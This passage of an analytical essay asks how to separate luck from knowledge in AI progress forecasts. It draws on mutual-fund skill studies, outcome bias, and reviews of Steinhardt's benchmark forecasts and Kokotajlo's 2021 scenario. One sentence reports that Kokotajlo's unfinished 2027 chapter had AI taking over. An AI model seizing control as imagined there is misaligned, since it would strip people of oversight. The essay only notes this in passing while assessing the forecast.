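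The strongest version of the claim that a correct lean reflects knowledge is that the group can time it, changing its forecasts before the pace of progress changes. To show that they had this skill in 2022, the XPT's domain experts would need a record of lower forecasts before earlier slow periods, or later forecasts that fall before progress slows. Those forecasts would also have to come before the news. A group that raises its forecasts after a striking result is reacting to events, which is useful but easier.

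### The best of many forecasters

Among thousands of funds, some will have excellent records by luck. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) point out in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* that an alpha of 10% a year over five years is extremely impressive for a fund considered alone, but much less so if that fund was the best of 1,000.

In teaching notes, the economist Cochrane explains how to tell whether funds differ by more than luck. If a fund's return varies over time with a standard deviation of σ, luck alone will make its average over *T* periods vary by about σ/√*T*. If the averages of many funds differ by more than that, some of the funds must have skill or its opposite.

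Real returns don't fully fit this formula's assumptions, so researchers simulate luck with a method called the bootstrap. They remove each fund's estimated alpha from its record, then draw at random from what is left to build artificial histories in which no fund has any alpha. The best artificial funds show how good a record luck alone can produce.

Kosowski and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the alphas of 1,788 American funds that had existed for at least five years between 1975 and 2002. Nine funds should have had an alpha above 10% a year after costs by luck alone, but 29 did. They estimated that about half of the funds with alphas above 7% had skilled managers and the other half had lucky ones. The evidence for skill was stronger before 1990 than afterwards, when many new funds opened.

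*Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) is less encouraging. Fama and French studied 3,156 funds over the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 273 months at random, with repeats, and used the same months for every fund. The real funds near the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year after costs. Yet in about 90% of the simulations, the fund at that rank had a higher alpha relative to its standard error. Most of the real funds at that rank had probably been lucky.

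Using the same months for every fund matters because funds often own similar shares and so have good and bad months together. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on British funds. Kosowski and colleagues' method gave narrower ranges for luck because it pools results over time, while Fama and French's gave wider ranges because it keeps the correlation between funds. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck under the first method, and all failed under the second. Kosowski and colleagues report that their findings hold when they allow for correlation, so the method may not fully explain the disagreement.

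Fama and French did find some skill before expenses. Their results are consistent with true alphas that vary across funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, but the typical standard error of a fund's estimated alpha was 3.4%. If both follow normal distributions and the average true alpha is zero, the expected true alpha of a fund with an estimated alpha of 10% is only about 1.2%. The best of 1,000 funds with no skill would have an estimated alpha of about 11%, if luck were independent across funds.

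AI forecasters who answer the same questions share much of their luck, so winning is even weaker evidence of skill. Imagine 101 forecasters who can't tell one question from another. One gives 0% to everything, the next 1%, and so on up to 100%. If 80% of the events happen, the forecaster who always says 80% wins with a Brier score of 0.16. If only 20% happen in the next period, the same person scores 0.52 and comes 81st. Someone would have won the first contest whatever the pace of AI, and observers could have mistaken that win for foresight.

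An analyst therefore needs to know how many people entered, including those who later stopped. About a third of the funds in Carhart's data had closed by the end of 1993, and funds were more likely to disappear after a bad year. Forecasters who were badly wrong about AI may also stop publishing forecasts, or stop mentioning the old ones. An analyst who looks up the records of today's well-known forecasters will see too many successes.

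### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is the amount of data. Fama and French had up to 273 monthly returns per fund, and an average of 112. Even so, bringing the typical standard error down to 1.25% would take nearly 70 years of returns. The AI forecasts from 2021 and 2022 cover only one or two periods, and common shocks keep their effective sample size small.

Fund analysts also agree on what the market did. There is no similar agreed record of the speed of AI progress, which could look fast on benchmarks and slow in revenue or everyday use. The surprise also depends on the reference forecast, and a poor choice can make a lean look like skill. If an analyst compares F and S, who can't tell the questions apart, and measures the surprise from an expected outcome rate of 70% instead of the midpoint of 50%, F's alpha becomes 0.16. With a reference of 30%, it becomes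 −0.16.

Another difference is that there is no agreed estimate of how much a lean in beliefs should improve a forecaster's results. Investors generally want a higher return for holding riskier assets, and the American stock market earned an average of 0.64% a month more than Treasury bills over the period Fama and French studied. A fund with a high beta should therefore earn more in the long run. Investors have little reason to pay a manager much for this, since they can buy the whole market cheaply through an index fund.

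Nobody knows how a lean toward fast AI progress should affect a forecaster's score on average. If progress keeps beating the reference forecast for decades, the lean will have been right and the reference too slow, but the regression would still attribute the resulting advantage to beta. However, people who wanted good forecasts in 2022 had no equivalent of an index fund to supply the right lean, so a group that supplied it for good reasons gave them something valuable.

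Finally, the simple regression assumes a steady beta, but forecasters change their minds. Even Fama and French left changes over time for later research. A forecasting group's lean can shift within weeks, as it did in the AI Digest survey after the o3 announcement, and the group has no shareholdings that would reveal its lean, as a fund does. A beta estimated from a group's forecasts in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to the same people's lean in 2026, unless they also recorded why they expected fast progress and what would make them expect less.

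## Using forecasters' reasoning to tell luck from knowledge

Some forecasters write down why they expect fast progress, so an analyst can check their reasons as well as their numbers. Both need checking because a forecast can be right for the wrong reason. Someone who looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago will read the correct time, but would have been wrong ten minutes earlier. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard examines such cases in his 2005 book *Epistemic Luck*. He argues that a true belief is lucky, and so not knowledge, if the same way of forming it could easily have produced a false one.

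The idea also applies to probabilities, even though a forecast of 70% is neither true nor false. In the invented example, Group F gives 70% to every "faster" event whether the world turns out fast or slow, so its good score in the fast world is like a correct reading from the stopped clock. A group that also said 70%, but would have gone lower if the early signs of fast progress had been weaker, has a better claim to knowledge.

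Pritchard distinguishes this from luck in coming across evidence. A passer-by who happens to glance through a window and sees a burglary is lucky to see it, but still knows that it took place. Similarly, a researcher who happened to work at a leading AI laboratory in 2021 was lucky to see new results early, but could still draw sound conclusions from them.

People tend to judge reasoning more favorably when they know it led to a good result, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in five studies, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*. They gave undergraduates descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with the results. In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and the patient either recovered or died. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they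 still rated the thinking as better, or the person as more competent, when the result was good. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and found a bias in the same direction.

A forecast's outcome is fair evidence about the forecaster, but their score already reflects it. A grader who also rates the reasoning more highly because the forecast came true counts the same outcome twice.

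### How Steinhardt graded his own reasons

The best AI example is Steinhardt's review of his forecasts for June 2023. In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, published in July 2022, he explained what he thought would raise the best scores on MATH and MMLU. His reasons came from a one-hour exercise in which he and his research group listed considerations, looked up figures and compared forecasts. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reviewed each reason.

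The best MATH score in July 2022 was Minerva's 50.3%. Minerva wrote out its reasoning step by step, attempted each problem many times and chose the most common answer. Steinhardt listed several ways to improve on Minerva, and the table gives his estimates of the gains in percentage points.

| Source of improvement on MATH | Gain he thought plausible in 2022 | Gain he attributed to it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
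| A better way to choose among many answers | 8, possibly up to 25 | none that counted |
| More training on mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance of model size and training data | 4, if it happened | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2, if it happened | 5 |
| More training data in general | not listed | 2 |

The gains in the last column add up to 18 points, although the score rose by 19.3, to 69.6%. In his review, Steinhardt recalled saying that a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine. In the original post, he gave 14 points as his 25th percentile and 21 as his median for the gain if a large organisation tried to improve the score. His median was slightly too high, although a reader who compares the result only with 14 will think he was too pessimistic.

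He identified most of the causes. The new record came from a version of GPT-4, which was probably larger and better trained than Minerva, and its developers had also taught it to write out its solutions in steps. But he had been thinking mainly of better ways to prompt a model, and the gain he credits to step-by-step reasoning came from further training on correct solutions. He also forgot that larger models usually get more training data, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4's extra training used only 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

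Steinhardt judged that the causes he named plausibly had roughly the effects he predicted, which seems generous. The top two items in the table, which he thought could add about 13 points, together contributed −1. The next three contributed 17 points, when he had thought 9 to 11 plausible. His total was close partly because these errors cancelled, as forecaster C's did in the invented example about compute.

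He deserves more credit for the first item than the table gives him. The contest's rules excluded a higher-scoring method, which was a better way to choose among answers. His score reflects only the result that counted, but a reviewer who reads his reasons can see that he was right about the method.

The attributions in the last column are also guesses. OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-4 for anyone outside the company to separate the effects of size, data and training. Steinhardt based the eight points for step-by-step reasoning partly on an earlier study in which a similar technique raised scores on a set of easier maths problems from 74% to 82%.

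On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models instead of work aimed at the test. GPT-4 set the record of 86.4% without any special training for MMLU. He gave a 20% chance to a significant advance in looking up outside information that systems would also use on MMLU, and the record-setting model did not use one. He gave a 65% chance that someone would combine the strengths of two existing models, one of them strong in science and mathematics. That forecast can't be scored, because OpenAI did not disclose how much mathematical text it used, and nobody outside the company can say for certain whether GPT-4 combined those strengths.

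Part of Steinhardt's MATH forecast had nothing to do with these causes. He also projected progress at 60% of its past rate, which gave 71%, and noted that he had underestimated progress before. His first median was 71%, but he raised it to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. The adjustment increased his error from 1.4 points to 3.4. Because his final number includes the crowd's opinion, it doesn't measure only his understanding of language models.

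### Checking the steps as well as the result

Steinhardt wrote down his reasons before the outcome was known and attached probabilities to some of them, which is most of what a fair test requires. But he also graded his own forecasts and, in ambiguous cases, decided the official MATH result, an arrangement he called "perhaps a bit sketchy".

An organiser can improve on this by asking forecasters to name the steps through which they expect progress to happen and to give each step a probability and a date. They also say how likely the final result is if the step happens and if it doesn't. Suppose two people each give a 70% chance that an AI system will pass 80% on some benchmark this year. One relies on a training run ten times larger than any before it. The other relies on a new design replacing the one behind today's language models. Each gives their own step an 80% chance, and gives the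 benchmark result an 80% chance if the step happens and 30% if it doesn't:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70$$

The larger run takes place, the new design never appears and a system passes 80%. Both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.09 on the result, but on their steps the first gets 0.04 and the second 0.64. The second forecaster had also said that passing 80% was unlikely without a new design, so the result contradicts the reasoning behind the successful forecast.

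Graders then rate the quality of the reasons, ideally as soon as forecasting closes, before outcome bias can affect them. Avoiding that bias later is much harder for AI forecasts, since it would be difficult to find a qualified grader today who doesn't know that ChatGPT succeeded. When the dates arrive, other people check whether each step occurred, without seeing who predicted it or how well that person scored.

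The list of steps also has to include some that forecasters expect not to happen. Someone who generally leans toward fast progress can predict that larger models, better data and new training methods will all arrive, and will get most of these right in a fast period. Their correct reasons could then reflect the same bias as their correct forecasts. Steinhardt's 20% estimate for outside information is useful because it was a judgement that one promising method would probably not matter.

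### What written explanations have shown

Studies of forecasters' explanations have mostly examined how people write. In a 2022 study of geopolitical tournaments, Karvetski and colleagues found that top forecasters tended to weigh opposing considerations more and to refer more often to comparison classes, or sets of similar past cases. In 2020, Zong and colleagues reported that a model could predict forecasting skill from language alone. They measured features such as uncertainty, readability and emotion in posts on a public forecasting site and in financial analysts' reports on company earnings.

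These findings could help an organiser identify good forecasters before any questions settle, but neither study tested whether the forecasters' reasons came true. Forecasters can also easily imitate writing about comparison classes, so its link with accuracy could weaken once they know that graders look for it.

In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median forecast for Cybench was much too low. Only a few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, but Epoch AI found two weaknesses in their reasoning. Some believed that companies would be reluctant to report high scores, and some said the tasks would be hard but did not extend the existing trend.

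The explanations also suggest that respondents mostly understood the revenue question but underestimated the growth. The question asked for the annualised rate at the end of 2025, which people could have confused with total revenue for the year. Of the 33 respondents who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full-year total. The other 22 explanations were too vague to tell. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold.

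Forecasters can also give good reasons for a forecast that misses. Respondents expected rapid gains on SWE-Bench Verified because reasoning models suited its tasks and companies were working hard to raise their scores. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and finds it slightly puzzling that the best score did not end up higher. When forecasting OpenAI's risk rating for biological and other weapons, many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, which Epoch AI also thinks was correct. But a model could also reach the higher rating by giving enough help to people with only basic training, and respondents underestimated that possibility.

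A grader who looked only at outcomes would mark down the reasoning in both cases. But the SWE-Bench respondents may have little to correct, while the weapons respondents reasoned well about only half of the rule.

### Whether a justified lean is a skill

The strongest objection to removing a group's lean is that the lean may reflect real knowledge. If its members expected fast progress because they understood scaling (the tendency of AI models to improve as developers use more computing power and data), removing their lean would also remove their skill. Sceptics reply that a group with the same lean and no understanding would have scored just as well. They add that once a thesis has come true, it is easy to find people who believed it.

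The lean counts as knowledge only if the evidence available at the time supported it. In July 2022, there was clear evidence that larger models would do better, but less evidence about how fast scores would rise. The largest version of Minerva scored 7 points higher on MATH than a version about a ninth of its size. Steinhardt thought improving much further through size alone would be expensive, so his forecast also depended on judgements about new techniques and how hard companies would try. Understanding scaling was therefore a good reason to lean toward progress, but not enough by itself to justify a particular number.

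For the group's lean to count as knowledge, its members must also have relied on that evidence. Some of the XPT's AI experts may have reasoned carefully from scaling while others were just enthusiastic about their field. If so, the lean came partly from knowledge and partly from temperament, and the group's average forecast can't show how much came from each.

Finally, the group must have been willing to forecast slower progress if the evidence had pointed that way. Steinhardt showed some sign of this when he expected progress on MATH to slow because large early gains on other benchmarks had often been followed by smaller ones. He also put the chance of no significant progress at about 12%, based on how rarely laboratories published major new models. Different publication rates would have changed his forecast, but not the forecast of someone who always expects rapid progress.

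The sceptics are right that a group without understanding could have earned the same score, as Group F does in the fast world. The score alone therefore can't show whether a group that earned it had any understanding. An examiner who sees a correct answer to a maths problem has the same difficulty, and asks to see the working.

Their point about selection is strong when someone picks out successful forecasters after the results are known, because the best record among many forecasters, like the best among many funds, may be due entirely to luck. The objection is much weaker for the XPT, because its organisers recruited the experts in 2022, before anyone knew the results. Experts who expected fast progress may still have been more willing to take part.

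Checking the steps in a forecaster's reasoning can help distinguish understanding of AI from a mere lean toward fast progress. Suppose that people who understand AI are right about 80% of the steps they name, and people who merely lean toward fast progress are right about 40%. If the steps are independent, getting four out of five right is 5.3 times as likely for a forecaster who understands AI as for one who merely leans toward fast progress. An analyst who began with a 50% chance that the forecaster understands AI should raise it to 84%. If all five steps depended on the same rise in spending, they would count as closer to one step, and one correct step would raise the chance only to 67%.

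An analyst should therefore credit a forecaster's lean to the extent that their recorded reasons proved correct, especially reasons that implied some developments would be slow.

### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. Because each year follows from the one before, readers can check both what he expected and how he thought it would come about.

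He expected companies to turn language models into chatbots, then have them write notes to themselves before answering, then combine several models into what he called bureaucracies. He thought that by 2025 it would be fashionable to run models for longer instead of making them bigger, and that AI assistants would finally become useful in 2026. These predictions closely resemble what happened, including the reasoning models and agents of recent years.

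*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition. Several scores changed after a discussion with Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. The grader also rated how hard each prediction had been to make, but already knew the outcomes, which makes difficulty hard to judge fairly.

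Reviewers have disagreed about what counts as a success. The 2025 grader listed the prediction that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, counted it as a failure because companies did train some bigger models. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then acknowledged that American chip restrictions and expert-level play at the board game Diplomacy had both come in 2022, years earlier than he predicted. The post's writer had helped Kokotajlo, the lead author, write *AI 2027*, so he had a reason to be impressed by Kokotajlo's record.

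Kokotajlo's own review is more useful for telling luck from knowledge. He told Collier that he worked out the order of events by asking what the obvious next step would be, but "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. By his account, then, he understood the order of events better than their pace, and the pace is the part of a forecast that a lean toward fast progress can make right or wrong.

His forecast of AI agents was right for a partly wrong reason. He thought developers would train language models to play games, with Diplomacy as the breakthrough, and that the resulting skills would make the models good assistants. Developers instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He was right if graders word this step in his reasoning as "developers train language models by rewarding success at tasks", but wrong if they word it as "developers train them on games". Graders therefore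 need to decide how detailed a step has to be before they know which version will help the forecaster.

Kokotajlo's scenario included both fast and slow predictions, which counts against a simple bias toward fast progress. He correctly expected no visible effect on economic growth. He overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories and how much AI propaganda would spread, but by his own account he underestimated how many people would use chatbots. Compared with Cotra's 2020 forecast, he expected algorithms and hardware prices to improve about 50% faster, but spending to be slightly lower. Algorithms did improve faster than she assumed, though by a much larger margin than he expected, and the later estimate for GPT-4.5 puts spending below her figure. A general expectation of faster progress would not explain why he forecast lower spending than she did.

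It is less clear how unusual his insight was. Thane (2025), a reader of *AI 2027*, asked whether Kokotajlo had made unusually good predictions or had simply paid attention to the right things before others did. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the scenario about right at the time. If so, his advantage over the public came partly from being well placed to see the evidence, which is Pritchard's harmless kind of luck. He could have had real knowledge in 2021 and still have little advantage now that many more people follow the same evidence. But nobody recorded what the people he knew expected, so we can't tell from his recollection how many of them would have forecast as well.

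Kokotajlo invited critics to produce a scenario from 2021 that was as detailed as his and more accurate. This is a fair challenge to someone who says the task was easy, but it doesn't solve the selection problem. That would require looking at every comparable scenario from the time, including the forgotten ones. His record also covers only the part he published. He later explained that his median date for advanced AI had been about 2029 and that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over. The successes up to 2024 mostly concern ordinary growth in AI's abilities, and are much weaker evidence for that chapter.

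People who grade forecasts later can at least state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard afterwards to suit a favoured forecaster. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) did this for eight major predictions from an essay that forecast artificial general intelligence by 2027. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to grade.

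### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

Even reasons written in advance may not explain a forecast. People can choose a number by instinct and then look for arguments to support it, or fail to mention an influence such as the crowd's forecast. Steinhardt disclosed that he had moved his forecast toward Metaculus's, but few forecasters describe their reasoning in such detail. Someone who understands AI well may also explain it badly, so a weak explanation is poor evidence of ignorance.

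An organiser can test whether a reason matters to a forecast by asking the forecaster to imagine that it is false. If someone attributes a 70% forecast to larger training runs, the organiser can ask what the forecast would be if companies stopped making training runs larger. If the answer drops to 40%, the forecaster is claiming to rely on that reason, and later forecasts can show whether the claim was true. If it stays at 70%, the forecaster is relying on something else, perhaps just a general expectation that AI will move fast.
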